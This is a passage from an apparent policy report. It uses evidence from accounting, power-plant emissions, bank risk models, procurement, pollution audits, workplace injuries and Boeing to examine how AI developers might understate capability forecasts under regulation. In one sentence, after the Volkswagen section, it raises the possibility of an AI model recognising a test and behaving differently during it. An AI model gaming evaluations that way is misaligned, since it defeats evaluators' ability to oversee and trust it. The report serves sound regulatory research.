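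Executives may simply sell after good news that surprised everyone, which would explain part of the gap between 66% and 54%. The researchers looked at changes from high to low forecasts to address this, but they couldn't observe what managers told analysts or why. They allowed for company size, growth, profitability and other factors, including several that the accounting researcher Dawn Matsumoto had linked to guidance in 2002, such as the risk of lawsuits. After these adjustments, companies that spent heavily on research relative to their assets were still more likely to meet or beat forecasts. AI developers also spend heavily on research, though few companies in the sample probably resembled them closely.

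Public guidance leaves clearer evidence than private conversations. *Expectations Management and Beatable Targets* (Cotter, Tuna and Wysocki, 2006) examined public guidance between 1995 and 2001 and found that managers were more likely to give it when analysts had started out too optimistic. Earlier work by the same three researchers, cited by Richardson and colleagues, found that analysts' forecasts tended to become pessimistic around the time managers released their own forecasts. Some of this guidance was presumably honest correction. But honest correction alone would bring forecasts down only to the expected result, so it wouldn't explain why they ended up below it.

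A low forecast can still hurt a company on the day it appears. Rees and Twedt (2010) mention Pilgrim's Pride, an American chicken producer that lowered its earnings guidance on 3 January 2006, blaming lower prices and poor results in Mexico. Its shares fell by more than 20% that day. The guidance may have been honest, but the fall shows how much investor confidence a company can lose when it lowers expectations. Managers who want a target they can beat have to weigh that loss against the later reward for beating it.

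The reward can be large because investors react unevenly. According to research that Richardson and colleagues cite, a company's shares fall more when it misses a forecast than they rise when it beats one by the same amount, especially if the company is growing fast. Shares also gain from beating a forecast even when the company had talked analysts down beforehand. Managers may sometimes want to miss a forecast instead. Teoh, Chang and Zhang (2009) examine the incentives to guide forecasts up so that the company misses them. A company about to buy back its own shares, for example, benefits from a lower price.

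The effect of publication on AI developers may therefore depend on timing. A company raising money a year before a model's release wants high expectations, so a low forecast would probably reduce investors' confidence. A few weeks before release, the company may prefer a forecast that the model will beat. If a low forecast then gained it $10 million overall, B would be −$10 million and the cost of understating would fall from $12 million to $2 million. Understating would then be more attractive if the forecast were published than if it were confidential. Nobody knows whether investors would reward a developer whose model beats a forecast score as they reward a company that beats an earnings forecast.

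### How far the accounting evidence applies to AI

Researchers can't observe accounting manipulation directly, and accruals models estimate it poorly. Researchers attribute whatever the model fails to explain to managers' choices, but a firm in trouble may honestly expect more customers to default and more of its stock to go unsold. Firms that ask for protection from imports are often in trouble, so some of the apparent manipulation may be real damage. These firms may also choose to ask just after an unusually good period has ended, which would make the fall in profits look suspicious even if the accounts were accurate.

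Godsell and colleagues argue that current methods can detect manipulation where researchers can clearly identify the incentives. Their comparisons between firms support this claim. The effect was greater where the accounts would set the tariff, and business trouble doesn't easily explain that difference, though it might explain low profits. The weaker effect among firms raising money is less conclusive, because healthier firms may attract investors more easily.

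Listed companies also publish earnings every quarter, under broadly similar rules, so investors soon learn whether a forecast was right. AI developers train major models far less often. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference such as 66% versus 54%, researchers would need about 260 forecasts in each group. Six AI developers, each with two major training runs a year, would take more than 40 years to produce enough forecasts for both groups. Investors would also have few past forecasts to help them judge a developer's honesty, and developers might change their tests and training methods before a pattern emerged.

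## What firms do when their own forecast sets their duty

Power companies, banks and public buyers make forecasts that determine how strictly the law regulates them. In each field there are signs that forecasters choose numbers that lead to lighter regulation. The evidence on power companies comes mainly from one long lawsuit, while studies of banks and public buyers draw on thousands of forecasts.

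### Emissions forecasts for old power plants

New Source Review, a US programme that Congress created in 1977, requires a permit to build any major source of air pollution. Plants that already existed need one only when their owner makes a "major modification", a change that significantly increases their emissions. The owner must then install modern pollution controls, usually at great expense. For sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, an increase of 40 tons a year counts as significant.

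The owner has to forecast the increase in emissions before construction begins. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and nearby states, explains the history of this rule in *United States v. DTE Energy Co* (2013). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to compare a plant's current emissions with the most it could emit after the change. Another court rejected that test for power plants in 1990 because the test assumed that they ran continuously. From 1992, the EPA let power companies forecast their actual emissions instead, and required them to track emissions for five years afterwards in case they had deliberately forecast too low.

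An owner now starts with the highest annual emissions it expects after the project and subtracts the plant's earlier emissions. It also subtracts any increase that the plant could have handled without the project and that has nothing to do with the project. Growing demand for electricity is the usual reason for such an increase, so lawyers call this step the demand growth exclusion. The owner's duties depend on the number of tons that remain:

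- At 40 tons or more, it needs a permit and modern controls.
- Between 20 and 40 tons, it needs no permit but must report its calculation and monitor emissions for at least five years.
- Below 20 tons, it has neither duty, though it must keep a record of its calculation if the increase would have reached 20 tons without the exclusion.

A low forecast can exempt an owner from the monitoring that would show the forecast was too low. In 2005 a federal court in Washington asked how EPA could catch firms that wrongly decided they had nothing to record, and EPA added the 20-ton threshold in response.

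### DTE Energy's forecast for Monroe

In March 2010 the utility DTE Energy began a $65 million overhaul of Unit 2 at its plant in Monroe, the largest coal-fired power plant in Michigan. About 600 workers spent 83 days replacing boiler parts and other equipment. The day before work started, DTE sent the state's environmental agency a forecast that came to this:

| | Tons a year |
|---|---|
| Increase in nitrogen oxides | 4,096 |
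| Increase in sulphur dioxide | 3,701 |
| Total increase | 7,797 |
| Less the amount due to demand growth | 7,797 |
| Increase for New Source Review | 0 |

The forecast increase in each pollutant was roughly 100 times the threshold, and DTE attributed all of it to demand. DTE also described the overhaul as routine maintenance, which would have been exempt in any case. The state took no action. EPA learned of the project in May, issued a notice of violation in June and sued in August.

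DTE was already spending $1.7 billion on modern controls at Monroe and planned to install some of them later. A permit would have required it to install Unit 2's controls during the overhaul, so DTE would benefit from avoiding the permit mostly by delaying that work. The delay meant more pollution for the public. EPA's expert estimated that the controls would remove at least 95% of the unit's sulphur dioxide and 90% or more of its nitrogen oxides.

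DTE took its figures from forecasts it had already given to the Michigan Public Service Commission, according to the dissenting opinion in the Sixth Circuit's *USA v. DTE Energy Co* (2017). EPA's rules require owners to consider their own statements and their filings with other regulators, so DTE could not easily have given EPA a much lower total. It kept the total and relied on an explanation that reduced the figure that counted legally to zero.

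This differs from the small adjustments near a threshold that the simple theory of shading predicts. If a rule lets a firm exclude from its forecast whatever has another cause, the firm can remove thousands of tons as easily as two. An AI rule would create the same opportunity if it let developers exclude dangerous abilities that users could already get from other tools. A developer could then forecast a very capable model and still report that the model would add almost no danger.

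DTE's reasons were that it expected coal to be cheap compared with natural gas in 2013, and that Unit 2 would have to run more that year because another unit was due to close for maintenance. It also argued that Unit 2 before the overhaul had been available for more hours than DTE expected to need afterwards.

Judge Martha Daughtrey, who wrote the lead opinion in 2017, found no documents to support the exclusion. She noted that Unit 2 had already been running whenever it could, but outages had kept it idle almost 20% of the time. The overhaul would let it run at least 12 more days a year, so at least some of the extra pollution would come from the project. When EPA reran DTE's own computer model, the model predicted falling demand.

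### Seven years in court

A district court dismissed EPA's case in 2011 because no measurements yet showed that emissions had risen. The Sixth Circuit reversed the dismissal 2-1 in March 2013. Judge John Rogers wrote that EPA could sue before any measurements existed if an owner had broken the forecasting rules, but that owners didn't need EPA's approval for their forecasts. Otherwise, he feared, a "project-and-report scheme" would become a system of prior approval, and companies would put off even improvements that reduced pollution.

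The district court took this to mean that EPA could make only a "surface review", and ruled for DTE again. In January 2017 the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling too, but each of the three judges wrote a separate opinion. Daughtrey held that EPA could examine the facts behind an exclusion. Judge Alice Batchelder thought EPA should lose but considered herself bound by the 2013 decision, from which she had dissented. Rogers, who had written that decision, now dissented because he thought DTE had met the basic requirements.

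Emissions from Unit 2 in 2011 and 2012 were below their earlier level, consistent with DTE's forecast of no increase, but they are little evidence of what would have happened without the lawsuit or what DTE believed in 2010. Demand for electricity had fallen, whereas DTE had predicted a rise. According to Rogers, the district court had also ordered DTE not to use the unit more than before the overhaul. All three judges accepted that, after the 2013 ruling, later emissions could not settle whether DTE had made its forecast properly.

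### The EPA memorandum and the settlement

In a December 2017 memorandum to the agency's regional heads, *New Source Review Preconstruction Permitting Requirements*, EPA's administrator gave up much of the power that the court had just confirmed (Pruitt 2017). The Louisiana Law Blog explains that EPA had long maintained that it could use its own forecast to decide whether a project needed a permit, but now intended to drop that position when the owner had followed the prescribed procedures. According to Utility Dive, the agency would no longer "second guess" companies' estimates. Four days after the memorandum, the Supreme Court declined to hear DTE's case.

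In a February 2019 letter, senators asked EPA's inspector general to investigate two officials who had worked on the memorandum (Office of Senator Whitehouse, 2019). Both had come from Hunton & Williams, the law firm that represented DTE in the lawsuit, and the senators thought they might have broken ethics rules. EPA rescinded the memorandum in December 2022 (E&E News, *EPA revokes Trump-era air permitting policy*). An owner's chance of having to defend a low forecast had changed twice in five years, though the regulations on forecasting had not changed. A company deciding how to forecast would have had to guess who would be running EPA when its case came up.

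DTE settled in May 2020, agreeing to pay a $1.8 million fine and spend $5.5 million on replacing buses (S&P Global, 2020). EPA announced that DTE also had to install pollution controls or switch to natural gas at four other power stations and keep Monroe's emissions within set limits. In a separate agreement with the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had joined the lawsuit, DTE committed to closing three coal plants by 2022. Planet Detroit's *Sierra Club, DTE agree to retire 3 coal plants by 2022* (2020) notes that DTE admitted no responsibility. DTE Energy (2020) stated that the settlement found no violations, while EPA's *District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan Decision on DTE Energy* (2021) refers to "DTE's violations". No court decided whether the company had deliberately misattributed the increase.

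The fine alone would not deter a company in DTE's position. At an interest rate of 5%, postponing a $400 million installation by one year would save a company $20 million, or eleven times DTE's fine. The work at other plants probably cost DTE far more than the fine, but DTE described the closures as plans that "remain on track", so not all of that cost came from the lawsuit.

*United States v. DTE Energy Co*, a law-review article that criticises the 2013 ruling, reports that EPA's enforcement had led to pollution controls at 461 of the country's 1,100 power plants by 2012. That figure doesn't measure how many owners had understated their forecasts, because owners also avoided permits by calling large projects routine maintenance.

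EPA's best evidence against DTE came from rerunning the company's model. An AI regulator could similarly rerun a developer's forecast if it had the small training runs and code used to make it. The result would be harder to interpret, though, because a capability score is much less well defined than a ton of sulphur dioxide.

### Banks' estimates of trading losses

Banks make so many forecasts that researchers can test them statistically. A bank's capital, the money it raises from shareholders, absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Capital is expensive, so banks usually want to hold less of it than regulators would like. Under standards from the Basel Committee, an international group of bank regulators, large banks may use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they must hold.

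A bank estimates the value at risk of the assets it trades. A one-day value at risk of $10 million at the 99% level means the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in 100. Regulators call a day when the loss exceeds the estimate an exception. An accurate model should average about 0.63 exceptions per quarter of 63 trading days, however risky the bank's trades are, because riskier trades should raise the estimate.

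The capital requirement is the estimated value at risk over ten days, multiplied by at least three. Banks with too many exceptions face a higher multiplier and closer scrutiny:

| Exceptions in the past year | Zone | Multiplier | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3 | No special scrutiny |
| 5–9 | Yellow | Between 3 and 4 | The bank must show that its model is sound |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | The regulator may suspend the model |

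Suppose a bank's honest ten-day estimate is $100 million, so it needs $300 million of capital. If it reports $80 million, it needs only $240 million. If its daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, its losses will exceed the reported figure on about 3.1% of days, or eight times a year instead of two or three. The bank would leave the green zone in about 89% of years, compared with 11% for an honest bank. Even then, the highest multiplier would raise its requirement to only $320 million, $20 million more than if it had been honest, and until then it would have had the use of an extra $60 million. The Basel test is good at detecting understatement of this size, but the higher multiplier is a mild penalty for a bank that urgently needs capital, and losing permission to use the model would be a harsher one.

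*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) looks for understatement at 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. It predicts the most understatement at banks with little capital, which gain the most from a lower requirement. When a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions (days when losses exceeded its forecast) during that quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. The paper estimates that such a bank had understated its risk by about 20%.

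A bad model can also cause exceptions. Begley and colleagues therefore compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter, so neither a permanently poor model nor a general market crash could explain the result. One other possible explanation was that the banks that lost the most capital in the financial crisis of 2007–2009 also had the models that performed worst during it.

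To test this, the researchers compared banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank that has already had four exceptions in three quarters can expect to reach the yellow zone whatever it does, so it has less to lose by understating its risk. Its model is probably not much worse than that of a bank with three exceptions, yet banks just over the boundary averaged 2.48 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.50 for those just under it. This is good evidence that incentives mattered, although only 24 of the 445 observations were in the yellow group.

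The timing also fits, because the link between low capital and exceptions was stronger after a bank's share price had fallen, when selling new shares would have been hardest. The link was strongest in the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, when regulators most needed reliable estimates from banks. In that quarter, a fall of one standard deviation in capital went with 4.35 more exceptions.

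From 2002 to 2006, banks' risk estimates were mostly too high. Banks averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter, about a seventh of the expected number. Begley and colleagues suggest that banks may have been cautious to stay in the green zone. Calmer markets could also explain the high estimates, since many models use up to three years of past prices and would still have reflected earlier turbulence. If caution was the reason, the same rule led banks to overstate their risk when they had plenty of capital and understate it when they were short.

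### Different banks, same borrower

For loans, a bank's main forecast is the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a higher probability means a higher capital requirement. Defaults are rare, so one bank's record is often too short to show whether its estimates are biased. But several banks often lend to the same company, and their estimates of its chance of default should be similar.

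Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used confidential reports from 15 banks on almost 15,000 large shared loans between 2010 and 2013. They compared each bank's risk estimate with the median for the same loan and found that banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. The gap between a low-capital and a high-capital bank reached one percentage point, which is large compared with the average estimate of 2.5%. They calculated that lower estimates could raise the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets (loans and other assets, adjusted for risk) on a typical loan portfolio by as much as 33%. Slides on the study, with the same title, give a smaller effect, a reduction in risk-weighted assets of up to 20%. The 2018 journal version, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, also finds that banks with less capital report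 lower risk.

Plosser and Santos found the same relationship between low capital and low risk estimates when they allowed for lasting differences between banks, so it can't be explained by some banks always being bolder than their rivals and believing their own low estimates. The effect was concentrated in loans to private companies, where banks have more freedom to judge the risk. Low-capital banks' reported estimates also did less to explain the interest rates they charged. These banks seem to have used information about their borrowers to set rates but left it out of their reports.

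Banks can also disagree for innocent reasons. Firestone and Rezende (2013) compared nine large American banks and found that their default estimates varied widely, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. More of them differed consistently in how much they expected to lose if a borrower defaulted. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues trace some of the disagreement over default to differences in models, incentives and private information. A low estimate from one bank is therefore weak evidence that it is deliberately understating risk, unless its estimates also fall when it has more to gain from low ones.

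An AI regulator could likewise ask several groups to forecast the same model's capabilities, but the comparison would be fair only if the developer shared the small training runs behind its next model. Banks that share a loan all know the borrower, whereas only the developer has seen those runs.

### German loans under two sets of rules

Germany's adoption of new Basel rules in 2007 came close to an experiment. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021 working paper, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022) covers 1,603 German banks, 45 of which chose to use their own models for loans. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, over several years. Meanwhile, the banks estimated default probabilities for all their corporate loans, but an estimate affected a bank's capital requirement only if the loan was in an approved portfolio.

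A company could therefore have a loan from one bank whose estimate affected its capital requirement and another from a bank whose estimate did not. Both banks were predicting whether the company would default in the same year. The estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower, which reduced the requirement for a typical loan by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The average figures for 2008 to 2012 show how far those estimates were from what happened:

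| | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1%–3.0% | 1.9%–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks reported the first group of loans as safer, although more of those borrowers defaulted and the banks charged them more interest. The higher interest suggests that someone at the banks knew about the risk. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

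Poor modelling is unlikely to explain the understatement. Supervisors approved the best models first, and Behn and colleagues confirmed that the approved models were better at distinguishing companies that defaulted from those that didn't. Banks with less capital also gave lower estimates for the same company in the same year, even when all the estimates affected capital. Understatement was worse under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

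The banks don't seem to have lowered the estimates on their existing loans, since a loan's estimated probability of default did not change significantly when it came under the new rules. But in 2009, the estimates fell short of actual default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues think the new incentives changed how well the banks' models measured risk, and they do not allege fraud. Their explanation would fit motivated reasoning better than deliberate lying.

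Supervision did not prevent any of this. German supervisors required a bank to have used a model for at least three years before they approved it, and banks had to validate approved models every year. In a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) report that banks have less freedom when their supervisors are more distant from them. They recommend relying more on simple rules, such as a minimum ratio of capital to total assets.

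### A floor under the models

The Basel Committee compromised in 2017. Banks could keep using their own models, but the models could not reduce risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure under the standard rules. Suppose the standard rules put a bank's risk-weighted assets at €100 billion. If its model gives €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion and gains nothing by lowering the model's figure further. If an honest model would give €85 billion, the bank can still gain by lowering the result to €72.5 billion. The floor limits the reward for understating risk but doesn't remove it. It also raises the capital requirement for a bank whose assets really are as safe as the €60 billion figure implies.

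An AI law could set a similar floor by requiring basic protection against theft for every training run above a certain amount of compute. The developer's forecast would decide only whether the developer had to do more. A low forecast would then save the developer less, and if it turned out to be wrong, the model would still have some protection.

The methods used to study banks would be much harder to apply to AI developers, because developers make only a few major forecasts a year, while a bank tests its estimate of trading losses about 250 times a year. Begley and colleagues note that a bank may want to understate its risk to investors as well as regulators, for fear that investors will withdraw their money. AI developers' investors usually want a high forecast, so the bank studies are a better guide to developers' confidential forecasts than to their public ones.

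### Contract values just below a threshold

Officials who buy goods and services for governments also make forecasts that decide which rules apply to them. Many countries require an open tender, in which any firm may bid, if a contract's expected value is above a threshold. Below it, officials may use a faster procedure and choose which firms to invite. An official who wants that freedom has a reason to estimate a value just below the threshold.

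Economists look for this by measuring bunching, an excess of values just on the cheaper side of a threshold. They sort contracts by expected value into narrow bands and count the contracts in each. They then fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands just below the threshold, and use the curve to predict how many contracts those bands would have contained if there had been no threshold. The usual measure is

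b = (actual number − predicted number) / average predicted number per band.

If the curve predicts 20 contracts in each of three bands and officials have placed 240 in those bands, the excess over the predicted 60 is 180 and b is 9. The method doesn't require anyone to know the true value of any contract, but it assumes that values would otherwise follow a smooth curve. That is doubtful because people like round numbers. A threshold of 20 million would probably attract some estimates even if it had no legal effect.

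Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, dealt with this by studying a threshold introduced in July 2006, when the Czech Republic began to let officials invite as few as five firms to bid for contracts below certain values. For construction, the limit was 20 million koruna, or about $1 million. A chapter in Palguta (2016) describes the study in detail. Its data cover more than 45,000 public purchases between 2005 and 2010, worth about $52 billion.

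After the reform, there were 581 more construction contracts just below the threshold than the curve predicted, which gives a b of 9.35. The b was 3.0 for services and 2.0 for goods. Officials probably have more freedom with construction and services because the work is harder to specify, while the price of a good such as a computer is easy to look up. The total excess was about 11% of all contracts awarded under the simplified procedure.

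Palguta and Pertold then compared the pattern after the reform with the one before it, which already included the effect of round numbers. The number of contracts in the last band below the threshold rose by 156% for construction, 113% for goods and 182% for services. The excess appeared within months of the reform for goods and services, and somewhat later for construction, where tenders take longer to prepare. It also stayed at the legal threshold as prices rose, whereas it should have moved up with inflation if public bodies had just needed more projects of a certain size.

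These comparisons are strong evidence that officials were responding to the threshold, but they don't show which contracts officials manipulated or how. An official might report a low estimate for an unchanged project, make the project smaller, or divide it into several contracts. Only the first understates a forecast. *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) found that officials in Colombia both lowered contract values and split contracts. An AI developer could also avoid a threshold by training a weaker model, which would be a reasonable response to the law and perhaps the one legislators wanted.

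Checks on Czech officials were weak. Engineers estimated a project's value from lists of standard costs, but the lists varied between public bodies and nobody enforced them. The national audit office could not impose penalties. Firms could bid more than the estimate, so a low estimate didn't limit what the buyer would pay. Some officials probably had corrupt motives, since Palguta and Pertold found that manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to firms that could hide their owners.

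Officials may also want more freedom for good reasons. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found substantial bunching in Italian public works, but only in administrations led by appointed rather than elected officials. Manipulation reduced the number of bidders and had mixed effects on price discounts, but improved other results. An AI developer might similarly understate a forecast because it thinks a duty is pointless. Whatever the developer's reasons, the understated forecast would mislead a regulator that relied on it to decide how well the developer should protect its model.

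Bunching would be hard to measure among AI developers because they make too few forecasts to fit a reliable curve. An extreme pattern might still stand out. If honest forecasting would put an average of one forecast a year in a narrow band below the threshold, the chance of finding four or more there in a given year would be about 2%. But to know what to expect from honest forecasting, a regulator would need to have collected forecasts before they affected anyone's duties, as the Czech government had collected contract values before its reform.

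## What self-reported emissions and safety data show

Firms in several industries have understated their self-reported measurements, even though an inspector can often check a measurement within days. Understating a forecast is less risky because nobody can compare it with the outcome when the firm files it, so regulators have no reason to expect more honesty in forecasts. An experiment in India shows how much it can help to improve the checks.

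### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced the country's first system of third-party environmental audits. Plants that could pollute heavily had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions in three seasons each year and send the results to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could ban any who filed inaccurate reports. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row.

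But the plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a plant could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, while taking and analysing the samples at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about $800, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

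With the regulator's help, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned about half of them at random to a different arrangement for 2009 and 2010:

| | Usual audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about $480 on average | A central fund, $900 |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of them without warning |
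| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, $700 to $1,050 an audit, depending on accuracy |

The researchers scored each auditor by subtracting the college's reading from the auditor's for each pollutant, then dividing by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings so they could average across pollutants. A score of zero meant perfect agreement. They paid the most accurate half of the auditors $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

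Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants with the usual audits, whose auditors did not expect it. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates, the solid matter in smoke, and that 73% of all these plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

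The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, but the colleges' did not. If plants had been cleaning their smoke just enough to comply, both sets of readings would have bunched. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Apparently it was cheaper for an auditor to write down a figure just inside the limit than to measure, even when the true figure would have made the client look better. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. Emissions vary from day to day, so some readings would have differed by chance, but chance would not explain why so many fell on the same side of the limit.

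Under the reformed arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, but auditors still put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, where the colleges found 14%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more pollution at the plants with reformed audits, so the improvement can't have come only from more honest firms joining the scheme.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The timing of the accuracy bonus provides some separate evidence on its effect. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the plants with reformed audits, while it stayed roughly flat at the other plants.

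Plants with reformed audits also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap, and capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Those plants risked the harshest penalties if their pollution was reported accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, compared with over 70% where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold.

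Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 a plant and brought $7,300 in benefits. They warn that two years may be too short a test, since the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors. About 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year under either arrangement, and the worst polluters may have been especially likely not to file. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the researchers later promoted the findings within Indian government agencies and the EPA.

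### Volkswagen and Chinese power plants

Repeating a measurement doesn't help if the firm has rigged the test, as Volkswagen did. Software in its diesel cars detected the official laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. After the results came out in May 2014, the company blamed technical problems for more than a year before admitting in September 2015 that it had used the software. In 2017 it pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

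The laboratory readings had been accurate, so a second laboratory would have got the same results, and investigators needed to measure the cars in normal use. AI evaluators have a similar problem if a model can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

In China, satellites provided a measurement of pollution that power plants could not manipulate. From July 2014, coal plants had to meet tighter limits on the concentration of sulphur dioxide in their smoke. Monitors in their chimneys recorded the concentration every hour, and the plants uploaded the results to a public website. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared these reports with readings from a NASA satellite. Because a satellite detects sulphur dioxide from every source in an area, the study focused on 35 plants that each had at least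 half of the coal generating capacity within 35 kilometres.

| | Less polluted regions | Most polluted and populous regions |
|---|---|---|
| Old limit (mg per cubic metre) | 400 | 400 |
| New limit | 200 | 50 |
| Fall in the plants' reported figures | 33% | 51% |
| Fall in the satellite readings | 21% | None |

In the less polluted regions, the satellite readings fell less than the reported emissions, which other sources of pollution would explain. When Karplus and colleagues included only plants with at least 70% of the local capacity, both measures fell by about 27% in those regions. In the most polluted regions, the plants reported a larger fall, but the satellite readings did not fall. The researchers looked for signs that nearby factories had increased their emissions enough to hide a real reduction, and found none.

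The evidence from the strictest regions comes from 190 monthly observations, which implies only about seven plants. These plants may also have shifted production to dirtier boilers without monitors, in which case every reported figure could have been correct. But they had a motive to falsify their data, because the new limit was expensive to meet and the penalties for false data had historically been lower than those for excess pollution. Their reported compliance also improved substantially after gaps in the data that lasted 19 days on average. The researchers conclude that manipulation is plausible but far from universal. Many plants openly reported violations, and just after the deadline, those in the strictest regions reported exceeding the limit about half the time.

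American power plant owners who forecast their emissions under New Source Review could understate them more easily than anyone could falsify a chimney reading, because satellites can't measure future emissions.

### Workplace injuries in the United States

Most American employers with more than ten workers must keep a log of work-related injuries and illnesses. The government uses the logs to estimate national injury rates and to choose which workplaces to inspect, so an employer that records every injury may attract inspectors.

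Researchers compare employers' injury records with insurance claims to estimate how many injuries the employers didn't record. Suppose employers recorded 600 injuries, insurers received claims for 700, and 420 injuries appear on both lists. The employers recorded 420 of the 700 insured claims, or 60%. If they recorded the same share of all injuries, the total is 1,000 (600 / 0.6), and they missed 400. This method, called capture-recapture, assumes that an injury's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. An employer that hides an injury may also discourage the worker from filing a claim, and the true total would then be higher than the estimate.

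Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues applied the method to Michigan in 2006 and estimated that the official survey missed up to 68% of work-related injuries and illnesses. In 2004, Paul Leigh and colleagues had estimated that it missed between 33% and 69% of injuries nationally. Some of these gaps have causes other than employers breaking the rules. The national estimate includes workers whom the survey didn't cover, such as the self-employed. Illnesses that take years to develop are hard to trace to a job. Insurers and the government also define a work injury differently, and some employers misunderstand what they have to record.

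A 2008 study by Tahira Probst and colleagues avoided some of these problems by comparing the injury logs of 38 construction contractors with medical claims from the same workers. Underreporting was worse at the firms that most needed attention. Contractors with a poor safety climate, where workers thought management cared little about safety, had left out 81% of the injuries they should have recorded, compared with 47% for contractors with a good safety climate.

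In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, described the incentives to underreport workplace injuries. Employers feared higher insurance costs and worried that a poor safety record would lose them contracts. Workers feared dismissal, or didn't want their colleagues to miss out on a prize for an injury-free month. More than a third of the occupational health practitioners GAO surveyed said employers or workers had pressed them to give less treatment than an injury needed, because injuries that need only first aid don't have to be logged.

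Each year the government audited the records of about 250 of roughly 130,000 workplaces in dangerous industries, an average of one audit per workplace every 520 years. In the Gujarat experiment, by contrast, auditors knew that a college would repeat one in five of their readings. Insurance claims could have provided a second measurement at every workplace, but nobody routinely compared them with the logs.

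### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then had to decide how much extra training pilots of the older 737 needed. Pilots could complete "Level B" training on a tablet in a few hours, but "Level D" required time in a full-flight simulator, which costs millions of dollars.

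Boeing had a great deal to lose if the FAA required simulator training for MAX pilots. Under a 2011 contract quoted by AirInsight, it would then have had to cut the price of every MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million. CBS News reports that this contract alone could have cost Boeing up to $400 million. The FAA group that set the training requirement relied on Boeing's technical pilots to tell it what was new about the aircraft.

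The best-established facts are those Boeing has admitted. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), the company accepts that two of its technical pilots conspired to deceive the FAA's training group between November 2016 and December 2018, and that this was a crime. Boeing first told the group that MCAS worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to much lower speeds. The pilots knew about the extension but did not correct the earlier account. The FAA required only Level B training, and its report on training for the MAX did not mention MCAS. Messages from 2014, quoted in the agreement, show how much the pilots thought was at stake. One wrote that "nothing can jepordize level b", and the other joked that people would blame him for costing Boeing "tens of millions of dollars".

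The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) goes further, drawing on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. According to CBS News's summary of the report, Boeing avoided presenting MCAS as a new function because that would have invited closer scrutiny and possibly simulator training. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the rules. But the finding fits Boeing's admission, and Boeing began to support simulator training in January 2020.

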